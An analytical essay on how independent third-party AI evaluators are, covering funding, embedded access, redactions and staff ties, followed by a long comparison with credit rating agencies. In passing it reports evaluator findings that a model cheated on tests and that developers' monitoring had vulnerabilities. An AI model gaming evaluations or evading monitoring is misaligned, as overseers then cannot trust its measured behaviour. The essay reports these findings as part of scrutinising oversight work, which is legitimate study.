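Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has many loopholes. The rule on control covers the developer under assessment but not its rivals, so OpenAI could in principle control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic. The question about employment covers only jobs held at the same time, so it would miss someone who left the developer last month or has a job offer from it. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

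Bak-Coleman's best example comes from METR's November assessment. METR could truthfully answer "No" to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment even though one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. But Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures in the assessment. The standard's general condition on conflicts of interest arguably already requires such a disclosure, so the loophole is more in the checklist than in the standard. It is still worth closing, because a less scrupulous evaluator could answer every question accurately and disclose nothing else. Closing it would take three more lines, on recent employment, past consulting and job offers.

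For the November assessment, METR completed the employment check and disclosed the redactions, but it still had to publish without most of its best material. Better disclosure wouldn't have given readers that evidence. The Forum's open letter on embedding, which is separate from AEF-1, deals with this problem more directly. Its signatories want companies to let evaluators release both findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for the listed interests. They also want evaluators to have prompt, unfiltered communication with company boards, and protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, over unflattering conclusions.

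A time limit on the developer's review would stop it from burying a report by taking months to respond. The limit might not have changed much in METR's case, because Anthropic could have argued that information useful to its rivals was intellectual property. An expiry date on redactions would help more. Secrets about how to train frontier models lose much of their value within months, so a developer could keep its head start and still let outsiders check the evidence a year or so later. Some redactions, such as instructions for bypassing a safeguard still in use, would need to last longer, and the evaluator could identify those.

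## Independence: what evaluators depend on

Readers who can't see redacted evidence have to trust the evaluator's judgment of it, so they have good reason to ask what the evaluator would lose by criticizing the developer bluntly. Strict conflict-of-interest rules don't guarantee that an evaluator will risk offending a developer, and an evaluator with few such rules may do so freely.

### Independence on paper and in practice

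Political scientists have studied this problem in government regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, distinguish formal independence from independence in practice. Formal independence depends on legal rules, such as how long the agency's head serves, who can dismiss them, where the budget comes from, and who can overturn the agency's decisions. A regulator is independent in practice if it forms its own views and can act on them day to day without undue pressure from politicians or the industry it regulates.

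Regulators often have formal independence without practical independence, or the reverse. Among 16 European regulators of finance, telecommunications and competition, formal independence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in practical independence from politicians. Germany's financial regulator seemed more independent in practice than in law, while Sweden's had strong legal protection but much less independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti conclude that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for practical independence. Sixteen cases are too few to show how closely the two are related in general, but a few clear exceptions are enough to support that conclusion.

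AI evaluators have less formal protection than these regulators. They rely on conflict-of-interest policies they wrote themselves and on contracts they negotiated with developers, which can be one-sided. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample terms that make both the assessor's work and the contract confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before the assessor publishes research from the work. OpenAI has since given its embedded assessors more freedom to publish.

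Gilardi and Maggetti judge a regulator's practical independence from industry by how often staff move between the two, how often the two are in contact, and whether the regulator has an adequate budget. Embedded evaluators will do badly on frequency of contact because they work in the developer's offices, which they accept in exchange for seeing more. The regulators most independent of industry took an active part in European networks of regulators, which gave them expertise and potential allies. The AI Evaluator Forum could do the same for evaluators if its members were willing to protest together when a developer mistreated one of them.

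Independence doesn't guarantee good results. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent formally and in practice, and employed more than 2,500 people, but still drew public blame for failing to prevent the financial crisis.

### Fees and free computing

The main AI evaluators disagree about whether to charge developers. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become an established industry that pays evaluators properly (*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest*, 2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Transluce may charge under its own policy if both it and the developer disclose the payment, but it had done no paid evaluations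 when it last updated that policy in November 2026.

OpenAI says that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash, free use of its models or both, and that some decline. It never makes payment depend on the results, so the current fee gives assessors no reason to favor a particular answer, but they may still want to win the next contract. METR receives no fee, though it still needs the developer's permission for the next assessment. However, an evaluator that charges has fewer donors to please than one that relies on donations.

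METR accepts free model access and tokens. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies that have provided them, and xAI has done so too. Gyges argues that METR's finances aren't independent, because tokens are the main product these companies sell and METR's free supply is worth millions of dollars.

If METR uses Anthropic's tokens to test an Anthropic model, Anthropic is only covering a cost of its own assessment. But METR also uses free tokens for research and engineering. Those tokens are a subsidy, because METR would otherwise have to buy them or do less work. METR could show how much this matters by publishing the value of what each company gives it and how much of that is used to assess the company's own models.

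When Transluce uses free computing in its research, it discloses this in the research. For its pilot at OpenAI, Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the devices and workspace. Such help is hard to avoid when evaluators work inside a developer.

### Donors

An evaluator that doesn't charge has to find money elsewhere. METR relies on donations, including about $17 million received through a philanthropic funding initiative, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Its other supporters include the Sijbrandij Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR tells prospective donors that it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

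In 2025, Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These were all unrestricted donations, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce refuses any funding that would give a donor editorial control or forbid Transluce to study a subject.

The figures are still high enough to matter, because Transluce would have lost almost two-fifths of its revenue if these donors had stopped giving, and many of them probably own shares that gain value if their employer succeeds. People with such shares may provide more of its revenue than the figures show, because Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic with a large shareholding and donated a month later would not be counted in the 32%.

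This money could push Transluce either way. Employees who donate to an AI evaluator may well want it to be tough on their own company. The larger group of donors works for Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, so readers could suspect Transluce of being too harsh when it assesses OpenAI. The same money would be a more serious problem if Transluce assessed Anthropic. Transluce deserves credit for publishing exact percentages, which let readers judge for themselves.

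*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a broader complaint about the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if a charity close to BP and Shell funded the companies' environmental inspectors.

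The comparison shows why such funding can look bad even if nobody interferes, but it doesn't show that the money makes evaluators lenient. Much of it comes from people who think AI could be extremely dangerous, and an evaluator that wanted to please them might exaggerate the danger. The greater worry is that if most evaluators depend on a few donors with similar beliefs, the evaluators may share blind spots, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

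### Shares and other business

Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The rule on shares is easy to apply. Transluce itself owns no shares in developers. It recuses anyone from evaluating a developer's systems if they, their spouse or a dependant has a significant financial interest in that developer. Apollo also recuses staff with a financial interest.

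Operational dependence is harder to judge. METR's embedded team depends on Anthropic for equipment, workspace and models during an assessment, although METR as a whole could keep operating without the company. If the criterion covered this temporary dependence, no embedded evaluator could meet it.

A developer can also own part of an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, as Bak-Coleman points out. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Even a small stake gives Goodfire an investor that would benefit if OpenAI did badly, or if Goodfire learned something useful from OpenAI's models. Since Goodfire is also helping OpenAI improve its training, it has reasons to please both companies. The AEF-1 standard would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds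 it, but wouldn't forbid the assessment because of it.

Consulting firms such as Accenture help businesses choose and install AI systems, so they can profit from the success of a model whose developer they assess. The AI Evaluator Forum wants developers to avoid embedded evaluators that have "other significant commercial business with them". A large firm with many commercial relationships with developers could fail that condition.

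On the other hand, Accenture could probably lose Anthropic as a client without much damage to the firm. A small nonprofit that specialises in frontier models has fewer commercial ties, but it may have more to fear from losing access because there are only a few developers it can study. The Forum's condition would exclude many consulting firms, but it wouldn't reduce the nonprofit's dependence on access. The Forum tries to address part of this problem by asking for funding mechanisms that assure evaluators of continued support after they publish unwelcome findings.

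### Colleagues and friends

People move between developers and evaluators. One METR employee credited in the Frontier Risk Report had recently left OpenAI, one of the four companies the report covered. A co-author of a Transluce report on GPT-4o had earlier consulted for OpenAI and is listed as a contributor to the company's own safety document on that model. Bak-Coleman uses both examples to show that AEF-1's question about simultaneous employment misses past work for a developer. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR.

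An evaluator who used to work for a developer brings useful knowledge, but may also have shares in the company, friends there or a grudge against it. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer is more worrying, because they have something to gain from it during the assessment. The METR evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic during the November assessment was in that position. METR disclosed the talks, but disclosure doesn't remove the incentive. METR could have taken the person off the assessment with little difficulty, unless nobody else on the small team had the necessary skills.

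Personal relationships can also create conflicts of interest that rules on shares and fees don't cover. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That rules out the most direct conflict, in which a board member's spouse investigates the company. But discussions about a board seat usually begin before the appointment, so they may have overlapped with the investigation.

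Under METR's test for conflicts of interest, which Bak-Coleman quotes, staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is a good one, but METR staff apply it themselves. They know and probably like the colleague in question, so they are likely to find the work more trustworthy than a stranger would.

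### Does dependence make reports too favourable?

All these ties can influence an evaluator, but the need for access is the hardest to avoid. The argument that this need biases reports is that evaluators need access repeatedly, and developers can withdraw it and are more likely to do so after a harsh report, so evaluators write reports that favour the developer.

Evaluators usually need developers to give them repeated access. METR can test downloadable models and publicly released products without a developer's help, but it needs permission to study internal models, training and monitoring, which are now the main subjects of its risk assessments. Access to one developer can't fully replace access to another, because only the developer itself can show how it runs its systems.

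Developers can stop working with an evaluator, as the contracts described earlier show. This is politically harder now that companies have publicly promised to use outside evaluators, but a developer can keep that promise while replacing one evaluator with another. Anthropic already works with several evaluators and is in early discussions with more, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators gives readers more than one opinion, but it also makes each evaluator easier to replace. A developer could then favour the least demanding one, much as bond issuers have shopped for favourable credit ratings.

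There is little public evidence so far that harsh findings make developers more likely to withdraw an evaluator's access. METR has repeatedly published findings that a developer might have disliked, and its access continued, according to the dates in its updates and evaluation list.

| Finding or complaint METR made public | Work METR later published or agreed with the same developer |
|---|---|
| April 2025: METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 | Evaluations of GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November |
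| October 2025: disagreements with Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | Review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 |
| March 2026: new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring | Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September |
| May 2026: inadequate support for Anthropic's claim that a risk was very low | Employee-like access from October |
| June 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for a robust measurement | Tests of OpenAI's monitoring, published in October |
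| October 2026: new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring | Agreement on embedded assessments, announced in November |

Developers have reasons to tolerate this sort of criticism. It helps them fix problems, and it makes the evaluator's favourable reports more credible.

Still, six cases can't prove much. If every critical report carried a 39% chance of losing access, METR would keep its access after six in a row about 5% of the time. The record therefore makes a very high risk unlikely, but the risk could still be quite large. Some of the later work may also have been under discussion before METR published the criticism.

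The findings weren't especially harsh, either. None was a recommendation to stop a major release. A company might accept a dozen criticisms of its evidence and still end its relationship with the evaluator over such a recommendation.

Published reports are also weak evidence of whether evaluators fear losing access. If an evaluator softens a finding before publication, the developer has less reason to retaliate, and outsiders see good relations and continued access, just as they would if the developer welcomed criticism. To tell the two cases apart, outsiders would need to compare early drafts with final reports, or find cases where an evaluator published something even though it expected to lose access as a result.

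**Reports therefore favour the developer.** The best evidence for this comes from METR itself, which, as the previous section described, left some unflattering claims out of the Frontier Risk Report and said that its need for good relationships had affected some of its judgments. This supports a modest version of the conclusion, that an evaluator gives developers the benefit of the doubt on marginal points. It doesn't show that METR has changed a main conclusion to keep its access, and the November disagreement over Anthropic's early warning threshold is some evidence that it hasn't.

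Evaluators may also have reasons to be too alarming. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a blog post about METR's work on Sol, objects to METR's statement that real validation requires deep access to a developer's systems. It argues that presenting an old problem as new, urgent and invisible from outside helps justify a permanent role for the evaluator. METR does benefit if people accept that deep access is necessary, but there is also evidence for its claim, since such access has let it find errors that outsiders couldn't have found.

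These pressures don't necessarily cancel out. An evaluator could exaggerate how dangerous AI is in general, which helps it raise money, and still be too lenient with the particular company that gives it access.

### When softening a finding pays

A purely self-interested evaluator may gain by softening a serious finding if a harsh report could end its access to the developer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that future access is worth $10 million to the evaluator in research and donations, and that the chance of losing it is 30% after a harsh report and 5% after a softened one. Softening the report lowers that chance by 25 percentage points, which is worth $2.5 million to the evaluator on average.

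The evaluator also risks its reputation by softening the report. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone exposes this, which would cost the evaluator $20 million in lost donations and future work. The expected cost is $2 million, so if softening the report is worth $2.5 million to the evaluator, it still has an expected gain of $0.5 million.

In general, softening benefits the evaluator when *d* × *A* is greater than *q* × *C*, where *d* is the reduction in the chance of losing access, *A* is the value of access, *q* is the chance of exposure and *C* is the loss from exposure. With the starting numbers, the two products are equal when the chance of exposure is 12.5%.

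| Invented case | Expected gain from keeping access | Expected cost of exposure | Net result of softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | $2.5 million | $2 million | Gain of $0.5 million |
| Most evidence stays secret, so the chance of exposure falls to 5% | $2.5 million | $1 million | Gain of $1.5 million |
| The evidence becomes public after a year, so the chance of exposure rises to 20% | $2.5 million | $4 million | Loss of $1.5 million |
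| Developers must explain any withdrawal publicly, so softening lowers the risk by only 10 points | $1 million | $2 million | Loss of $1 million |
| The evaluator has other developers to study, so access to this one is worth $2.5 million | About $0.6 million | $2 million | Loss of about $1.4 million |

Even if the evaluator reports that evidence was redacted, a softened conclusion is less likely to come to light while that evidence stays secret. The last case also assumes that the other developers don't react. If they would all avoid an evaluator that had criticised one of them, working with several companies would make the evaluator more cautious, because it would have more access to lose.

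Small changes can be more tempting than large ones. Suppose deleting one unflattering remark lowers an evaluator's chance of losing access by 3 percentage points, which is worth $300,000 to it. If the deletion has a 2% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the evaluator only $2 million, the expected cost is $40,000. An evaluator that would never alter a main conclusion could still make a dozen such deletions and produce a noticeably more favorable report.

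Most evaluators aren't purely self-interested, and many chose this work because they worry about AI. Conscience and professional pride discourage them from softening their findings. But research on financial auditors suggests that people can favour a client without noticing it, so evaluators' interests could still affect their judgement.

### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic mainly because the two are too close. The best evidence is METR's own acknowledgement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In Gyges's view, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, as would one whose managers had such a history with the client's managers. If METR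 applied the same standard, it might have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

Gyges also traces a financial connection between METR and Anthropic. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, which got its money from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would receive it, but concedes that this can't be proved.

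The social argument is stronger than the financial one. The money passed through two other organisations before it reached METR, and nobody has shown that anyone at Anthropic influenced the grant or could punish METR by stopping the next one. However, METR's ban on donations from developers' employees doesn't cover investors, so it wouldn't have prevented this grant. Friendships influence evaluators more directly. A person may find it hard to write that a friend has been careless with a dangerous technology, however carefully their employer screens its donors.

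Gyges also objects that METR is too small. It had about 35 employees, few of whom worked directly on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands. Six evaluators can't watch a company of that size the way supervisors might watch a bank. They can still answer a narrow question well, and finding one serious contradiction in a company's account may not take a large team.

AI companies and safety officials responded to the complaint about social ties by telling Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of developers are well placed to assess models. This explains how the ties arose but doesn't make them harmless. It is also less persuasive for the parts of an assessment that don't need experience at a frontier developer, since METR could give those to people with no connection to the company.

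METR's record is a better reply. It had published all three of the Anthropic findings in the table above before Gyges wrote in September, and it criticised the company again in November. An evaluator that existed only to provide cover for Anthropic would have had little reason to publish any of this. METR can evidently embarrass Anthropic, but its record can't show what it would do if the truth threatened the company's business.

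Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants the evidence itself to be public, though she isn't replying to Gyges. She considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies when the science of loss-of-control risk is so young. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. If the evidence were public, an evaluator's friendships would matter much less, because people with no ties to the company could check the evaluator's reasoning.

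Cotra is right that public evidence is a better safeguard than trust in any one evaluator. But much of the evidence from METR's most ambitious assessment remains secret, so there isn't yet enough public evidence to answer Gyges's criticism. METR's relationship with Anthropic matters more when readers can check less of the evidence.

Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could do this without any developer's permission. To protect privacy, the firm could leave out names and report how many evaluators had close personal or financial ties to the company being evaluated, what work they did and whether METR had recused any of them.

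## Credit rating agencies: paid by those they rated

AI evaluators have published too few reports to show how much an assessor's dependence on a developer affects its judgment. Credit rating agencies provide much better evidence. They have graded borrowers for more than a century, mostly at the borrowers' expense since the 1970s, and economists can compare the grades with what later happened to the debt.

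### From investors' money to issuers' money

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, given as a letter grade. AAA is the best, followed by AA, A and BBB, with lower grades for riskier debt. A company, city or country that sells a bond is its issuer, and a better grade usually lets the issuer pay less interest.

John Moody published the first ratings of company debt in 1909, in a book that graded most listed American railroad bonds. No regulation yet relied on his grades, and public information largely explained them, but investors still took them seriously. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that a bond's yield, the return investors demand for holding it, rose if Moody graded it lower than its market price implied.

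At first, agencies sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), did the same in July 1974. Issuers are easier to charge, because an investor who buys a rating can pass it on to others who haven't paid. But an issuer wants a high rating, while an investor deciding whether to lend generally wants an accurate one. Fees for ratings that issuers request grew to 80% to 95% of the agencies' income, according to Kruck.

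### How the law came to depend on ratings

US regulators began using ratings in the 1930s and did so widely from the 1970s, mostly in rules for investors. A bank that owned riskier debt had to hold more capital as a cushion against losses, and some institutions could not buy low-rated debt at all. Regulators had too few analysts to judge every bond themselves, so they used the agencies' ratings to determine how risky each one was.

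In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, created a category of recognised credit rating agencies. Seven firms were recognised early on, but mergers reduced them to Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and the SEC admitted no newcomer until 2003. By 2004 at least eight federal statutes, about fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations referred to ratings.

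In the RIT model, the SEC is the regulator, the rating agency is the intermediary, and the bank or insurer that must obey the rule is the target. The issuer pays the agency, although it is not the rule's main target. A generous rating could benefit both the issuer, by lowering its borrowing costs, and a bank, by letting it own higher-yielding debt without setting aside more capital.

The rules also guaranteed the agencies customers. An issuer that wanted to sell to regulated investors needed a grade from a recognised agency, whether or not anyone thought the agency was good at its job. Kruck cites the legal scholar Frank Partnoy, who describes the agencies as selling "regulatory licenses". An agency that sells licences has less to lose from inaccurate grades than one that sells only information.

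### How mortgage securities got their grades

Before 2008, investment banks bought thousands of home loans, pooled them, and sold claims on the repayments as mortgage-backed securities. They divided each pool into layers called tranches. In a $100 million pool, a $20 million bottom tranche might absorb the first losses, so holders of the top $80 million would lose nothing until losses passed $20 million. Collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) applied the same method to pools of other debts, which often included tranches of mortgage securities. Banks could sell tranches rated AAA at low interest rates, so they wanted those tranches to be as large as possible.

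A few banks arranged most of these deals. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites an SEC sample in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) and 11 accounted for 92% of the related CDO deals. An agency that upset one of these banks could lose work on many deals.

Rating agencies seem to be more lenient with repeat clients even when those clients are ordinary companies. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that firms with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. If the agency had given them better ratings because it had learned that they were safer than they looked, these firms should have defaulted less. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these firms' bonds.

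The process itself gave arrangers many chances to push for a higher grade. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, describe how it worked:

1. The arranger ran the agency's own rating software, which was free, and so usually knew the likely result before asking for a rating.
2. It sent the agency an outline of the deal. The pool of debts was often still incomplete, so the agency's analyst worked from a projection of what it would contain.
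3. The agency and the arranger could then discuss the assumptions and revise them. The sale usually depended on getting particular grades, which the prospectus named in advance.
4. If they couldn't agree, the arranger could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency.

An agency typically received its full fee only if it issued the rating, and investors didn't see the preliminary ratings that arrangers had rejected. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, acknowledged that "a lot of rating shopping" went on. He said the market didn't know which agencies had looked at a deal without being hired to rate it.

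The business was extremely profitable. The three agencies' combined revenue rose from $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, according to figures presented to the U.S. Congress in October 2008. The chair of a U.S. Senate subcommittee that investigated the agencies said most of the increase came from rating complex products.

In 2006, Moody's gave its top grade to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day. They were worth $869 billion, and 83% were later downgraded. These figures come from a statement at a 2010 hearing of the official inquiry into the crisis, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. Only a handful of American companies had the same grade at the time of the hearing.

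The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the crisis could not have happened without the rating agencies. A Senate panel called the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 perhaps the most important immediate trigger, as Insurance Journal (2011) reports. A downgrade gave investors bad news, but where a rule relied on ratings, the downgrade could also force a bank to find more capital or stop a fund from buying the debt, and these effects hit many institutions at once.

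### Evidence that payment affected the grades

The inflated ratings before the housing crash don't by themselves show that issuer payment was the cause, because almost everyone was too optimistic about housing. The switch to issuer payment in the 1970s provides a cleaner test, because Moody's and S&P switched four years apart. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

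When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A stronger economy can't easily explain this, since it should have raised both agencies' ratings of the same bond.

Ratings rose by about 20% of a category on average, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up by a full category. The rise lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which Jiang and colleagues value at $51,000 a year in 1974. That saving corresponds to a bond of about $51 million.

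S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the expected fee was higher or because the issuer was weaker and had more to gain from a good grade. The study is therefore persuasive evidence that payment mattered, and that ratings didn't rise merely because paying issuers gave the agency more information, some of it reassuring. But the effect was small, nowhere near enough to turn bad debt into AAA debt. Corporate bonds in the 1970s had many issuers and fairly familiar risks, so an agency had less reason to please any one client and less freedom to do so.

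Griffin and Tang obtained data from one of the three main agencies on 916 CDOs, the products at the centre of the crisis, issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each deal that qualified for AAA under the agency's model with the share the agency actually rated AAA. In their 2009 draft, the actual share was larger in 84% of cases, and across the whole sample it exceeded the model's share by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

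The agency made its largest adjustments to the deals that did worst in the model. For the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA tranche of 42.6%, and the agency raised it to 69.4%. It added almost nothing for the top fifth.

Analysts can have good reasons to override a model, such as an unusually experienced manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang tested these and other likely reasons, but none explained the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later, whereas good judgment should have made the ratings more accurate.

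The agency departed from its own rules in another way. Griffin and Tang reported in the final version of their study, in 2012, that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA. After correcting for both problems, they found that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. Their 2009 draft estimated the resulting overvaluation at about $86 billion for the whole sample.

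The study covers only one agency and doesn't show why the analysts made these adjustments. It does rule out the simplest excuse, that the agency honestly reported the output of a model that turned out to be wrong.

### The arithmetic of rating shopping

Issuers can get inflated ratings even if every agency is honest, by publishing only the best rating they receive. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one step too high or one step too low, and the agencies err independently. A single rating is right on average. If an issuer gets two ratings and publishes the better one, the published rating is too low only when both agencies err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time. It is one step too high the other three-quarters of the time, so the average bias is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 steps upwards. With three ratings, the average bias is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75 steps.

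Real errors vary in size. If they follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of *s*, the better of two ratings is too high by an average of *s*/√π, or about 0.56*s*, and the best of three by 3*s*/(2√π), or about 0.85*s*. In the table, *s* is one step on the rating scale, and the last column shows how often a bond that is really one step below AAA would still be rated AAA.

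| Honest ratings obtained, with only the best published | Average bias | Chance that the published rating is too high | Chance of an undeserved AAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | 50% | 16% |
| Two | 0.56 steps | 75% | 29% |
| Three | 0.85 steps | 88% | 40% |

The bias grows with *s*, so issuers gain most from shopping when the agencies disagree most. Skreta and Veldkamp (2008) use this to explain why ratings went wrong when they did. Agencies disagree little about simple bonds but more about complex products, which gives issuers of complex products a wider range of ratings to choose from. Issuers who shop therefore have a reason to make their products more complicated.

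If the agencies use similar data and methods, their errors tend to be similar, so the issuer gains less from shopping. If the correlation between their errors were 0.75, the biases in the table would be half as large. Investors could correct for shopping if they knew how many ratings an issuer had obtained, but they could not know this because preliminary ratings were not published. If an issuer obtained two independent ratings and had to publish both, their average would have no bias, and its typical error would be about 30% smaller than that of a single rating.

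Shopping explains only part of what happened to CDOs. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) found that tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one of them. If shopping were the only cause, the tranches with one rating should have done worse, since their issuers may have rejected a less generous agency. The paper also found that agencies adjusted their results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. An arranger may not have needed to reject an agency if the agency already knew what its rival would offer.

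### When reputation fails to discipline an agency

The agencies have long replied that they would be foolish to inflate ratings, because nobody would pay for ratings that investors no longer trusted. Bolton and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out when this is true.

In the model, an agency privately learns, with some error, whether an investment is good or bad. It offers the issuer a rating, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish. Some investors understand the agency's conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. If the agency knowingly gives a bad investment a good rating and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on.

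An agency inflates its ratings when the fee it can charge is greater than the reputation it expects to lose:

2 × *a* × *g* − *u* > *e* × *p* × *R*

Here *a* is the proportion of investors who trust ratings, and *g* is the price they would pay per unit of an investment they believed was good. The 2 is there because they would buy two units. The agency can charge only what its rating adds to *u*, the amount the issuer could earn by selling the investment without a rating. On the other side, *e* is the chance that the agency's information is right, *p* is the chance that a bad investment defaults, and *R* is the value of the agency's reputation.

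In an invented example, 60% of investors are trusting, *g* is $10 million and *u* is $4 million, so the agency can charge $8 million for a good rating. If its information is right 90% of the time and bad investments default half the time, an agency that inflates has a 45% chance of exposure. With a reputation worth $15 million, its expected loss is $6.75 million, which is less than the fee, so it inflates. If only 50% of investors are trusting, the fee falls to $6 million and the agency does better by rating honestly. But if good economic times then cut the default rate of bad investments to 20%, the expected loss falls to $2.7 million and the agency goes back to inflating, even though its reputation is as valuable as before.

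Reputation therefore restrains rating agencies least in a boom, when investors ask fewer questions and few bad investments fail. It also restrains them less when the customer is large or frequent. Both results fit the mortgage market before 2007.

Over a wide range of conditions in the model, the market is less efficient with two rating agencies than with a monopoly. Two honest agencies produce more information than one, but the issuer can hide the less flattering rating. Bolton and colleagues note that other researchers found the quality of corporate bond ratings fell as Fitch became a stronger competitor to Moody's and S&P.

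The model probably overstates how well reputation keeps rating agencies honest. Bolton and colleagues assume that after a default investors can tell whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, which they themselves call somewhat extreme. Real agencies could blame defaults on the housing market.

In the model, an agency would no longer gain by inflating a rating if the issuer paid before seeing it. Issuers could still shop for favorable ratings unless agencies had to publish every rating they produced. An agency sure of its fee would also have less reason to spend money on getting the rating right, so someone would have to check its methods.

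### The case for honest error

The agencies blamed the housing market. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told the Senate in *Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel* that the 2006 mortgages at first performed as expected, and that the economy then deteriorated in an unprecedented way. According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, S&P said that it, "like many others", had not foreseen how fast and how far the housing market would fall. S&P's president pointed out that the SEC had found no evidence that his firm compromised its standards to please issuers. The SEC had examined more than two million emails, and Griffin and Tang accept that the evidence of misconduct in them consisted mostly of a few embarrassing messages.

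A mistaken assumption could have done enormous damage without any dishonesty. Suppose a tranche loses money only if more than 20 of 100 mortgages default, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is below one in a thousand. Now suppose that one year in ten brings a housing slump in which 30% of mortgages default, while in other years about 8% do. The average default rate is still 10%, but the chance of a loss is now about one in ten. An analyst who had the right average but assumed the defaults were independent would have underestimated the chance of a loss by a factor of more than a hundred.

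Skreta and Veldkamp's objection that errors alone don't produce bias holds for independent errors, which make some ratings too high and others too low. But a mistake that every agency shares can push thousands of ratings in the same direction.

*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), from the Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the issuer-pays arrangement on different grounds. Even among the mortgage products that did worst, lower ratings went with higher default rates over ten years. This shows that the ratings helped distinguish riskier securities from safer ones, but they could still have been inaccurate, because raising every grade by three steps would leave the order unchanged. A regulator who bases a bank's capital requirement on its AAA holdings needs the grades themselves to be right, as well as their order.

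Error probably explains much of the size of the disaster, but it can't explain why S&P's ratings rose when it changed who paid, or why the weakest CDOs got the largest upward adjustments. Error and the conflict of interest also reinforced each other, since an agency that earned record profits from a flawed model had little reason to look for the flaw. The Commission's list of what went wrong at Moody's includes both faulty models and pressure from paying clients, along with the pursuit of market share, too few resources and a lack of public oversight.

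### Taking ratings back out of the law

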